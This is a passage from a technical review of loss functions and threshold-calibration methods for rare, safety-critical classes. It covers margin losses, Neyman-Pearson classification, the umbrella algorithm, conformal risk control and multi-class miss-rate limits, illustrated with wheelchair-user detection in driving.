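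Logit adjustment applies a correction of 4.6 between a class with 10,000 examples and one with 100, which matters when rm is 5 but hardly at all when rm is 500. The factor Δ multiplies r, so its effect persists as r grows.

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proved this for linear classifiers with two separable classes. As the outputs grow, training approaches a boundary at which Δm is equal for the nearest examples of the two classes, so

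m_rare/m_common = Δ_common/Δ_rare

To make the rare class's margin 3.2 times as wide, an engineer has to give that class a factor 3.2 times *smaller*. The loss on the rare class then shrinks more slowly as the outputs grow, so training keeps moving the boundary away from that class's examples.

The small factor hurts the rare class at the start of training. Kini and colleagues show that it initially has the same effect as a cost weight of the same size, so a factor of 1/3.2 cuts the class's influence to less than a third. Ordinary training already works against rare classes at this stage. According to *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026), in a simplified starting state it raises the scores of classes with more examples than average and lowers the others. Kini and colleagues therefore use a vector-scaling loss that combines additive terms, which help the rare class early on, with multiplicative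 factors, which set the final boundary.

They showed the difference on simulated data with 100 training examples, about a tenth of them from the rare class. Once the classifier had enough features to separate the examples, logit adjustment performed the same as an ordinary maximum-margin classifier, while the multiplicative correction had a lower balanced error. LDAM as Cao and colleagues implemented it may be less prone to fading, because they rescale the last layer's features and weights to length 1, which stops the logits from growing without limit.

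### How wide the margin should be

A model simple enough to solve gives a very different result from the fourth root. In *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, Mor and Carmon (2025) assume that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, that the clouds' centres lie at right angles to one another, and that the data have far more dimensions than there are training examples. They analyse a linear classifier trained on these data until its loss reaches zero.

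They calculate the pairwise error, which is the chance that a member of class y gets a higher score for class k than for its own class. The largest pairwise error is a lower bound on the error of the worst class, which can exceed it by at most a factor equal to the number of classes. With two classes, the two quantities are the same. For ordinary cross-entropy without a learned constant for each class, the pairwise error approaches

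Q( s√N_y / √(1 + N_k/N_y) )

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t, s is the strength of the class's signal, and N_y and N_k are the numbers of training examples. As the common class grows, this error approaches one half.

Suppose s is 0.3 and the rare class has 100 examples. The rare class's error is 1.7% when the other class also has 100 examples, and 38% when it has 10,000. The extra data raise the error because their noise dominates the direction that the classifier learns for the rare class. If the classifier also learns a constant for each class, the worst-class error approaches 100%. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the loss that falls off as a power of the margin, proved that in a similar two-class setting with strong imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier's error on balanced test data is at least 12.5%.

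The best margins in Mor and Carmon's model reduce the 38% to 0.14%. When all signals are equally strong, those margins are inversely proportional to class size, so the rare class's margin is 100 times as wide as the common one's, compared with 3.2 times under LDAM. Logit adjustment after training also works in the model, and with equally strong signals it does at least as well as the best margins. But if the classifier learns a constant for each class, the best correction is proportional to the class count rather than to its logarithm.

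The multi-class vector-scaling loss gives each class's score its own factor. Mor and Carmon also found that, on some datasets with three or more classes, this correction alone leaves the worst-class error near one half, while the best margins bring it close to zero. Their alternative applies a single factor, set by the true class, to all the score differences.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to driving networks. When Mor and Carmon fine-tuned an image network on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, the results only partly matched the theory. Class-specific factors did about as well as the alternative but were more sensitive to tuning. The theory describes infinitely long training of a linear classifier on fixed features, whereas a driving network learns its features and its training usually stops much earlier.

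### Weights from neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in a network's last layer when the network keeps training on balanced data that it already fits perfectly. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points move to equal distances and angles from one another. The weights that compute each class's score line up with that class's point, and the network in effect labels each input by its nearest point. Unbalanced data disturb this symmetry. In an extreme form called minority collapse, the weights for different rare classes converge, so the network can no longer tell those classes apart.

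Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, use the balanced pattern as a target for cost weights. They prove that every class has the same average loss in a fully collapsed network, and that a network whose class losses stay unequal cannot reach this state. For a class with average loss L, they choose the weight w that minimises

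(wL − L̄)² + α(w − w₀)²

where L̄ is the mean loss over all classes, w₀ is a starting weight, normally 1, and α controls how close w stays to it. The solution is

w = (L̄L + αw₀)/(L² + α)

On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, this method raised accuracy on balanced test data from 41.6% to 47.9%. Inverse-frequency weights instead lowered it to 38.2%.

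Oddly, with w₀ = 1, the formula gives a class whose loss is above average a weight below 1. This evens out the weighted losses but reduces the influence of the classes that the network handles worst. A further factor in the method raises the weight of classes that appear in few training batches, and may explain much of the gain. The choice of target is also open to question because, as Mor and Carmon point out, finding a direct link between neural collapse and error on new data remains an open problem.

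### Six losses compared on cell data

Dong and Zhong (2026) compared these losses on a biology task in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They trained three networks to identify cell types from gene activity, using three datasets, six losses and three random starts for each combination, or 162 runs in all. They defined a class as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training cells. The table shows average recall on the rare classes for each dataset, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank members of a class above other inputs across all thresholds.

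| Loss | Multiple sclerosis | Blood cells | Pancreas | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.596 | 0.610 | 0.710 | 0.712 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.687 | 0.634 | 0.772 | 0.728 |
| Class-balanced weights | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.746 | 0.734 |
| Focal loss | 0.605 | 0.625 | 0.704 | 0.719 |
| LDAM | 0.644 | 0.625 | 0.767 | 0.690 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.632 | 0.685 | 0.766 | 0.700 |

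None of the six losses was best on all three datasets. Logit adjustment raised recall about as much as class-balanced weights did, but it had the lowest precision on rare classes. Class-balanced weights and LDAM raised both precision and recall. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and every loss used its default settings.

Four rare classes remained almost unrecognised under every loss. Among the other rare classes, those with the fewest training examples gained the most from replacing cross-entropy. The inputs were gene activity, which differs greatly from camera images, so the ranking of the losses may not carry over to driving.

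### What a margin leaves undecided

None of these losses takes a target recall as an input. An engineer can choose a margin, a factor or τ, but must then measure the resulting miss rate. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* extends logit adjustment to correct the scores towards any chosen class shares, not only equal ones. In the running example, a miss rate of 5% corresponds to acting as if 78% of inputs were critical. Calculating that share requires knowing how the scores of both classes are distributed.

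The margin bound can't supply the missing figure either. Its full form includes the term √(ln(2k/δ)/n_j), where k is the number of classes, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and n_j is the number of training examples in class j. With two classes, a δ of 5% and 100 rare examples, this term alone is 0.21, so the bound can't guarantee a miss rate below 21%. Getting the term under 5% takes about 1,750 rare examples. The bound also includes a term for the network's complexity, which is usually much larger for a deep network. Cao and colleagues use the bound to choose the ratio between margins, which doesn't require the bound to be tight.

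Supporters of margins can reply that engineers should use the threshold to set the miss rate, and use training to produce scores that rank critical inputs above the rest. A better ranking lowers the false alarm rate at whatever miss rate the engineer later chooses, just as separating the classes more widely does in the running example.

The reply is sound, but it depends on whether margin losses improve the ranking. With two classes, logit adjustment after training cannot improve it, because it adds the same constant to every score difference. The fourth-root derivation also only shifts the boundary, so any improvement has to come from better features learned during training. The film reviews offer some evidence of this, since LDAM with late weights made fewer errors on both classes than inverse-frequency weights did, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. The cell data are evidence against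 it, since LDAM had the lowest area under the precision-recall curve, below even plain cross-entropy. But that area averages over all levels of recall. A safety-critical class needs few false alarms at high recall, and only comparisons at a fixed high recall can measure that.

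## Fixing a limit on misses and calibrating a threshold to it

In Neyman-Pearson classification, an engineer starts with the miss limit α, rather than choosing cost weights or margins and then measuring the resulting miss rate.

### The case for a limit

Safety engineers already write requirements as limits on misses. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a full safety argument for a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking in a driving simulator. One requirement is that the detector miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Anyone with labelled test images can check that by counting misses, but counting can't establish whether one miss is as bad as 360 false alarms.

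A limit on misses also spares engineers from having to put a number on harm to a person. Doctors face the same difficulty. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, points out that some effects of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify precisely. Clinicians instead fix the accuracy a test must reach on one group, such as the share of sick patients it must catch, and then look for the best accuracy on the other group.

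The limit protects members of a class equally well however rare the class is, which a fixed cost per miss does not.

A limit on misses also works without the accurate probabilities that the cost rule needs. The network's score only has to tend to be higher for critical inputs, because the threshold comes from the scores of held-out examples, not from a formula that treats scores as probabilities.

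The choice of α still needs a justification, which in practice can be weak. Alongside the 7% limit, SMIRK's developers required 93% accuracy within 80 metres. They took this figure from a worked example in a guidance document and then checked it in simulation. This is better than guessing, but it doesn't derive the figure from the harm that misses cause.

### The best classifier under a limit

If M is a classifier's miss rate and F its false alarm rate, the Neyman-Pearson problem is to

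minimise F subject to M ≤ α

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the equivalent problem for statistical tests in 1933. According to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021), nobody applied their solution to classification until this century.

Papers name the errors differently. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, label the critical class 0 and call a miss on it a "type I error" or "false positive", so a missed cancer is a false positive. In an ordinary statistical test, the type I error is the false alarm. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) calls the rare class "negative" and warns that medical papers may call it "positive". The safest way to read any of these papers is to check which class the limit protects.

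Let f_c(x) be the density of input x among critical inputs and f_b(x) its density among background inputs. Neyman and Pearson's lemma states that the best classifier raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio

L(x) = f_c(x) / f_b(x)

is at least k, with k chosen so that the miss rate is exactly α.

*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a teaching note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains the ratio with marginal costs and benefits. The note sets a limit on false alarms, but the same argument works for a limit on misses. Suppose a classifier never raises an alarm, and we then let it raise alarms in one small region of inputs after another. Each region around a point x adds recall in proportion to f_c(x) and false alarms in proportion to f_b(x). We reach 95% recall with the fewest false alarms if we add the regions with the highest ratio first, since they add the most recall per false alarm,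 and stop at 95%.

If many inputs have a ratio of exactly k, the classifier may have to decide some of them at random to hit α. The statement of the lemma in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2011) covers this case.

In the running example, the ratio is exp(2s − 2), which rises with the score s, so a threshold on s gives the fewest false alarms of any rule based on s with the same miss rate. A miss rate of 5% requires Φ(t − 2) = 0.05, which gives t = 2 − 1.645 = 0.355. The false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(0.355), or about 36%.

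### The price implied by a limit

The standard way to solve a problem with a constraint is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier μ, which gives the Lagrangian

F + μ(M − α)

For a fixed μ, this is a weighted sum of the two error rates minus a constant. Raising an alarm at x adds f_b(x) to the sum, and dismissing x adds μf_c(x), so the alarm is the better choice when L(x) ≥ 1/μ. The cost rule raises an alarm when λπf_c(x) ≥ (1 − π)f_b(x), where π is the critical class's share of inputs and λ the cost of a miss in false alarms. The two rules are identical when

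λ = μ(1 − π)/π

At the threshold of 0.355, the likelihood ratio is exp(−1.29), or 0.275. That makes μ equal to 3.63 and λ equal to 3.63 × 99, or about 360. Other limits imply other prices:

| Miss limit α | Threshold t | False alarm rate | Implied λ if π = 1% | Implied λ if π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 24% | 174 | 1,750 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 36% | 360 | 3,630 |
| 1% | −0.33 | 63% | 1,400 | 14,200 |

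As long as the two classes overlap, accepting more misses always allows fewer false alarms, so the classifier with the fewest false alarms under the limit misses as often as the limit allows. Some fixed weight on misses relative to false alarms would give the same classifier, so weights and limits lead to the same set. As the class becomes rarer, a fixed weight lets the miss rate rise, while a fixed limit raises the number of false alarms per avoided miss. On a motorway where one input in 100,000 shows a wheelchair user, the 5% limit implies weighting one miss as heavily as about 363,000 false alarms.

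Anyone who sets a limit on misses therefore implicitly accepts a value for a life, even though they don't have to state it in advance. The trade-off is easy to work out. In the running example, tightening the limit from 5% to 4% would prevent one miss in every 10,000 inputs and add about 400 false alarms. An engineer who sees that figure and keeps the limit at 5% has judged that preventing one miss isn't worth about 400 more false alarms. The better argument for limits is that outsiders can check them and that they don't give people less protection for belonging to a smaller group.

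### Why matching the limit on held-out data fails

Nobody knows the densities f_c and f_b for camera images, so engineers use the network's score in place of the likelihood ratio. They choose the threshold with a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. The obvious method is to take the highest threshold with no more than 5% of the set's critical examples scoring below it.

Tong and colleagues tested this method on simulated data. They used the two normal distributions from the running example but centred the critical class at 0 instead of 2, which makes the problem a mirror image. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points, with each point equally likely to come from either class, and set a threshold for each dataset so that the observed error on the critical class was at most 5%. Because they knew the distributions, they could calculate each classifier's true error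 on that class. Only about half of the classifiers had a true error within the 5% limit. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

The method fails because of sampling error. The observed miss rate varies around the true one, so a threshold that sets the observed rate at 5% leaves the true rate above 5% about half the time. With 500 critical examples, the true miss rate will mostly lie between about 3% and 7%. More data narrows this range, but about half of the classifiers still exceed the limit.

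Results can be worse without any threshold calibration. In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to screen molecules for properties such as the ability to cause mutations. They report that advanced networks without calibration can exceed the intended error limit in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments, even when overall accuracy is high.

Fitting the score and the threshold to the same data also biases the recall estimate upward. Huang studied linear classifiers that maximise accuracy on one class while holding observed recall on the other at 95%. The classifiers' recall on new data was below 95% on average, because the procedure picks the combination of features whose recall happens to look best on the training data.

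Huang notes that any method that converges to the best possible classifier must converge to a miss rate of exactly α, so with a finite sample its miss rate will sometimes exceed α. To guarantee a miss rate of at most α, a method therefore has to target a lower rate, which causes some extra false alarms.

It is difficult to decide how far below α to set the limit. Rigollet and Tong, who combine simple classifiers by weighted vote, replace α with α − κ/√n, where n is the number of critical examples and κ comes from a general inequality. For two simple classifiers, one common loss function, and α and the failure probability δ both at 5%, κ is about 11.8. The tightened limit is then above zero only with more than 56,000 critical examples, over a hundred times the number of wheelchair boxes in nuScenes.

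### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues' umbrella algorithm avoids such inequalities by calculating the exact probability. It works with any method that gives each input a score, including neural networks. Written for scores that are higher for critical inputs, the steps are:

1. Split the critical examples at random into two halves. Put one half in the training set along with all the examples of other classes, and keep the other half, n examples, for calibration.
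2. Train the network.
3. Score the n held-out critical examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each number of misses m, calculate the probability v(m) that a threshold with m held-out misses has a true miss rate above α:

   v(m) = Σ_{j=0}^{m} C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ

5. Find the largest m for which v(m) is at most δ, and set the threshold at the score ranked m + 1 from the bottom. Raise an alarm for every input that scores at least this much.

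With 200 held-out critical examples and α = δ = 0.05, the probabilities are:

| Held-out misses allowed | Probability that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 58% |

At most four of the 200 may be missed, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

To prove this, let q be the score below which exactly 5% of all critical inputs fall. A threshold misses more than 5% of them exactly when it is above q. We don't know q, but each held-out example has a 5% chance of scoring below it, independently of the others. The number of the 200 examples that score below q therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 200 tosses of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. The fifth-lowest score is above q only if four or fewer of the 200 scores fall below q, which has a probability of 2.6%. If several inputs can share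 the same score, the probability is at most 2.6%.

This argument doesn't depend on the network's architecture, its training loss or the shape of the score distribution. The number four follows only from n, α and δ, so the engineer knows it before looking at any scores and can't accidentally tune it to the data. When Tong and colleagues applied the algorithm to their 1,000 simulated datasets, at least 95% of the classifiers met the limit.

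The proof requires the held-out critical examples to be independent of the training data and of one another, and to come from the same distribution as future critical inputs. Two hundred crops of the same five wheelchair users don't meet this requirement. The calibration set must also contain at least 59 critical examples, because with fewer, even a threshold with no misses fails the test at these settings.

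The algorithm withholds half of an already scarce class from training. Tong and colleagues suggest repeating the random split several times and combining the resulting classifiers by vote. In their simulations, the combined classifier still met the limit, and its errors on the other class were less frequent and less variable, but the proof covers only a single split.

The safety margin raises the false alarm rate. A threshold at the fifth-lowest of 200 scores gives a true miss rate of 5/201, or 2.5%, on average. In the running example, a miss rate of 2.5% means a false alarm rate of 48%. Someone who knew the distributions could set the miss rate to exactly 5%, which would lower the false alarm rate to 36%.

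Tong and colleagues also used the method to help users choose α, based partly on how many false alarms they could tolerate. For each candidate threshold, they plotted an upper bound on the error for the critical class against a range for the other error. One of their datasets was for predicting whether a government-led mass killing would start in a country in the next year, and 60 of its 6,365 observations were positive. They concluded that an analyst who wanted a false alarm rate of no more than 40% could reasonably set the miss limit at 20%, with a failure probability of 10%. The bounds hold for each threshold separately, so choosing one after seeing the whole plot weakens the guarantee somewhat.

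### Limiting the expected miss rate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that allows more misses. For a miss limit, their rule is to choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(held-out misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 held-out examples, the number of misses plus one, divided by 201, must be at most 5%. Nine misses give 10/201, or 4.98%, and ten give 5.47%, so the rule allows at most nine.

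The rule assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, as with independent draws from one source. A new critical input is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places when ranked by score with the 200 held-out examples. With the threshold at the tenth-lowest held-out score, the classifier misses the new input only if that input ranks among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10/201. The "+ 1" in the rule amounts to assuming that the new input will be a miss.

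The general version also covers losses between 0 and some maximum B, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a network fails to mark. If R is the average loss on the calibration set, the condition becomes

nR/(n + 1) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The loss must never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. The miss rate satisfies this, since lowering a threshold can't create a miss.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%. The standard deviation across splits was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%.

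Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied the same kind of rule to two publicly available neural detectors. Each image received the score of its most confident box. With a common fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images showing fire or smoke and the other 8.4%. Sandireddy then calibrated the thresholds on half of the test images and measured the errors on the other half, averaging over 200 random splits:

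| Miss limit | Misses, detector 1 | False alarms, detector 1 | Misses, detector 2 | False alarms, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

The typical threshold for the 5% limit was 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other, so no single threshold would have suited both. False alarms rose steeply at the 1% limit, partly because the detectors produced no box in some images of fire or smoke. Those images scored zero, so only a classifier that raises an alarm for every image would catch them.

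### Testing each threshold

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis is that the true error rate exceeds α. The calibration data yield a p-value, which measures how surprising the observed errors would be if the hypothesis were true. The method accepts thresholds with low enough p-values, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of the accepted thresholds meet the limit. The user can then pick any of them, such as the one with the fewest false alarms.

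Testing more thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of tests. With 100 candidate thresholds and 200 held-out examples, a threshold then passes only if it produces at most one miss. A better method for a miss limit is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from most to least cautious, and stop at the first failure, which needs no correction. With binomial p-values, this method allows four misses out of 200, the same number as the umbrella algorithm.

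Learn then Test adds little for a single limit on misses. It becomes useful for meeting several limits at once and for error measures that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, such as the share of alarms that are false.

*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) calibrates a threshold for a system that analyzes video of gallbladder surgery and confirms, before the surgeon applies the first clip, that the anatomy is clearly exposed. The dangerous error is to confirm when it isn't. With a threshold calibrated to keep this error below 10% on average, the system wrongly confirmed 8 of 39 disputed test videos (21%), in which only one of three experts had judged the exposure sufficient.

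Xiang and colleagues then required the threshold to pass a separate test for each of several groups, including the disputed videos. With the new threshold, the system wrongly confirmed only 2 of the 39, but the share of properly exposed cases it confirmed on time fell from 35% to 10%.

Their result shows that any limit on a class as a whole can let errors concentrate in one part of it. Under a model of how experts vote, they prove that among all rules with the same average error, the one that confirms the most good cases also wrongly confirms the most disputed ones. Sandireddy found a similar imbalance. The two detectors met the 5% limit overall but still missed more than 8% of images that showed only smoke. A 5% limit on missed wheelchair users could likewise hide a much higher miss rate for those in unusual chairs or partly hidden behind parked cars.

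### What each guarantee covers

Huang calls the two kinds of guarantee "control in expectation" and "control in probability". The difference between them lies in what counts as random. For 200 held-out examples, a 5% limit and scores without ties, the figures are the same for every network:

| Method | Misses allowed | True miss rate, on average | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
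| Match 5% on held-out data | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| Umbrella algorithm | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Conformal risk control limits the miss rate averaged over two random draws, the calibration set and the next critical input. If many teams each collected their own calibration set and then tested their threshold on one new wheelchair user, at most 5% of those tests would end in a miss. The guarantee doesn't apply to any one team's threshold, and about one calibration set in 20 would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 7.7%.

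For the umbrella algorithm and Learn then Test, the failure probability δ refers only to the draw of the calibration set. With probability at least 95%, that draw produces a threshold whose miss rate over all future critical inputs is at most 5%. In the remaining cases the miss rate is higher, and the engineer cannot detect this from the calibration data. Once the threshold is set, its true miss rate is fixed, so the 95% is not the chance that a given day of driving stays within the limit.

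The high-probability guarantee fits a vehicle fleet better than control in expectation. A manufacturer would normally calibrate a network once and install the same threshold in every car, so an unlucky calibration set would affect every wheelchair user the fleet meets until the next update. A guarantee that holds only on average over possible calibration sets would not protect them. Liu and colleagues prefer control in probability for the same reason. Control in expectation gives a lower false alarm rate, about 36% in the running example instead of 48%. It is also more defensible when engineers recalibrate often with fresh data, because lucky and unlucky thresholds then even out over time.

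Neither kind of guarantee limits false alarms. If a network's scores were pure noise, the umbrella algorithm would still keep the miss rate below 5% with the stated probability, by raising an alarm for more than 95% of all inputs. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, show a milder case. They ran the umbrella algorithm on 1,000 random splits of data on whether criminal defendants in the United States reoffended, with a 25% limit on one of the two errors. That error was typically below 25%, while the other was well above 25%.

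Learn then Test can also limit false alarms, but sometimes no threshold meets both limits. In the running example, no threshold has a miss rate of at most 5% and a false alarm rate below 36%, so a test that required both would almost always reject every threshold. SMIRK's developers set a separate limit on false positives. They reasoned that a driver can still brake when the system misses a pedestrian, but can't counteract the car's braking for a pedestrian who isn't there.

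## Limits for several classes, and the option to abstain

A classifier can always meet a limit on misses for one class, if necessary by assigning every input to that class. Limits on two classes can conflict, because a classifier can't assign every input to both. Driving software separates a dozen or more classes, and its engineers may want limits for wheelchair users, cyclists and emergency vehicles at once.

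### When limits conflict

Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, state the general problem. If M_k is the miss rate of class k, the task is to

minimise Σ_k w_k M_k subject to M_k ≤ α_k for every class k that has a limit

The weights w_k set how much each class's errors count once the limits hold. When there are two classes, with a limit on one and all the weight on the other, this is the ordinary Neyman-Pearson problem.

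Suppose a network gives every rider on two wheels a score that follows N(0,1) for cyclists and N(2,1) for motorcyclists, and the classifier picks "motorcyclist" above a threshold t. It misses at most 5% of motorcyclists only if t is at most 0.36, and at most 5% of cyclists only if t is at least 1.64. No threshold meets both limits, and by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, neither does any other rule based on this score. The lowest limit both classes can meet is 15.9%, at t = 1. To bring both miss rates down to 5%, the network would have to separate the two means by 3.3 instead of 2.

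If the planning software treats cyclists and motorcyclists alike, merging them into one class removes the conflict between their miss-rate limits. Otherwise the engineer needs looser limits or a better network. With a dozen classes, the engineer can't find such conflicts by adjusting a single threshold.

### From limits to weights

Tian and Feng attach a multiplier μ_k ≥ 0 to each limit, as in the two-class case, and add the limits to the objective:

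Σ_k w_k M_k + Σ_k μ_k (M_k − α_k)

Each multiplier works like a fine for exceeding a limit. For fixed multipliers, this is a cost-weighting problem, and the best classifier picks the class with the largest value of

(w_k + μ_k) p_k / π_k

where p_k is the probability of class k given the input and π_k is the class's share of the data. What remains is to find the right multipliers. Let G(μ) be the lowest value of the whole expression that any classifier can reach with multipliers μ. A classifier that meets every limit pays no fines, since each M_k − α_k is zero or negative, so its weighted error is at least G(μ). This holds for every choice of multipliers, and the highest G gives the tightest bound. Under suitable conditions that bound equals the best achievable weighted error, and the multipliers that produce it also produce the best classifier.

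The same bound reveals impossible limits. If the weights w_k add up to one, no classifier's weighted error can exceed 1. A value of G above 1 therefore proves that no classifier meets all the limits. For the cyclists and motorcyclists, take weights of one half each, limits of 5% and the same multiplier μ for both. The best classifier then uses t = 1 and misses 15.9% of each class, so

G = (½ + μ) × 0.317 − 0.10μ = 0.159 + 0.217μ

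At μ = 4 this is 1.03, so the limits cannot be met. With limits of 20%, G becomes 0.159 − 0.083μ, which is highest at μ = 0. Both multipliers are then zero because the classifier meets the limits without them.

G is not known exactly, so Tian and Feng offer two algorithms to estimate it. NPMC-CX fits the class probabilities on the whole training set and calculates G from the same probabilities and data. This estimate is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. NPMC-ER splits the training data in half, fits the probabilities on one half and counts actual errors on the other. Its estimate can have several peaks, so the algorithm searches only a bounded range of multipliers. Both algorithms report that the limits are infeasible if the highest value of G they find exceeds 1.

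### How well the limits held

In one simulation, Tian and Feng drew three classes from five-dimensional normal distributions, limited the miss rates of two classes to 5% and 1%, and minimised errors on the third. They used between 1,000 and 9,000 training examples and repeated each setting 500 times. Ordinary classifiers did not meet the limits. Both algorithms brought the miss rates close to the limits but made more errors on the third class. With small training sets, NPMC-CX sometimes wrongly reported that the limits could not be met. The two limited classes lie so far apart that a classifier can meet both limits by ignoring the third class.

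They also combined each algorithm with four kinds of classifier on three real datasets:

| Data | Examples | Limits | Ordinary classifiers | Combinations close to or below all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dried beans, 7 types | 13,611 | 5%, 1%, 3% | all four met only the 1% limit | 6 of 8 |
| Satellite images, 6 types of ground | 6,435 | 15%, 20%, 10% | met one or two of three limits | 8 of 8 |
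| Dementia records, 3 groups | 302 | 10%, 2% | one of four met both limits | 5 of 8 |

The two failures on the beans have different causes. NPMC-CX with a random forest exceeded the 5% limit, probably because the forest had overfitted the data that the algorithm used to choose the multipliers. A deep network that fits its training set perfectly risks the same problem, so NPMC-ER looks like the safer choice for driving. But NPMC-ER needs more data. With a support vector machine, its error on the bean type with the 1% limit varied widely between runs. That type had about 52 training examples, which left 26 for counting errors, so a single miss gave an error rate of 3.8%.

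For the dementia records, Tian and Feng enlarged the training set fivefold with synthetic patients, each interpolated between two similar real patients. All eight combinations then met the limits. Synthetic examples may improve a classifier, but a guarantee still requires independent examples, because synthetic ones contain no information about patients unlike those already recorded.

The theory guarantees only that each miss rate will be at most α_k plus a term that shrinks to zero as the data grow. With a finite sample, miss rates that cluster around a limit will often exceed it. The guarantee also requires that the estimated probabilities approach the true ones, that few examples lie near the decision boundary, and that some choice of multipliers yields a classifier that meets the limits. The umbrella algorithm requires none of these conditions.

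Tian and Feng extend both algorithms to limit how often one particular class is mistaken for another. An engineer could then allow at most 1% of wheelchair users to be labelled "something else" while tolerating many more labelled "adult". This suits driving better than a limit on the overall miss rate, which counts both errors alike, but the guarantee is just as approximate as it is for that limit.

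### Ranking classes by vulnerability

*Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) obtains a high-probability guarantee by limiting fewer kinds of error. It ranks the classes by severity and limits only under-classification, which means assigning a patient to a less severe class than the true one. These limits never conflict, because assigning every patient to the most severe class satisfies them all.

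With the classes severe, moderate and healthy, the method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data to estimate the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of the three classes.
2. Label a patient severe if p₁ is at least t₁. The umbrella algorithm gives the highest safe value of t₁ from held-out severe patients.
3. Label any other patient moderate if p₂/p₃ is at least t₂, and healthy otherwise. Set t₂ with the held-out moderate patients whom step 2 did not label severe.
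4. Repeat with lower values of t₁, and keep the pair of thresholds that produces the fewest remaining errors on further held-out data.

Step 3 avoids some unnecessary caution, because a moderate patient already labelled severe can't be under-classified. If 60% of moderate patients reach step 3, a 5% limit on the whole class allows an error of 5/0.6, or 8.3%, among them. To be cautious, the method adds a margin to that share. With 250 held-out patients the margin is 13 percentage points, which lowers the permitted error to 6.9%.

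Wang and colleagues tested the method on 864 people from 20 datasets of gene activity in blood cells, of whom 318 had severe COVID-19, 353 had mild or moderate disease and 193 were healthy. They tried four ways of summarising the data and three kinds of classifier. Ordinary training assigned more than 20% of severe patients to a less serious class on average in every combination, and more than 40% in many. The hierarchical method was set with error limits of 20% and a 20% allowed probability of exceeding them. It stayed within that probability, and the overall error rose only slightly. Ordinary classifiers called only about 10% of moderate patients healthy, well within the limit, so the method could allow more of these errors in order to label fewer healthy people as moderate.

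A driving version could rank wheelchair users above other pedestrians, pedestrians above cyclists, and cyclists above people in cars. It would limit how often the classifier assigns someone to a lower-ranked class and tolerate errors in the other direction. This only makes sense if the car is at least as cautious around someone it has assigned to a higher-ranked class. But a wrong label can lead the software to predict the wrong path, as in the Tempe crash. That can happen whether it labels a pedestrian a cyclist or a cyclist a pedestrian, so neither error is clearly safer. Emergency vehicles don't fit naturally into this ranking, because other traffic has to give way to them for reasons unrelated to vulnerability.

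The limits' failure probabilities also add up. With ten limits at 5% each, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%. Keeping the total at 5% means allowing each limit only 0.5%. For a 5% limit on the miss rate, this raises the minimum number of held-out examples from 59 to 104 per class.

### Wrong labels in a rare class

All these methods assume that annotators label the data correctly. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, cite an estimate that about 5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. When annotators make mistakes, the examples with a given label include some from other classes, and this contamination is worst for a rare class.

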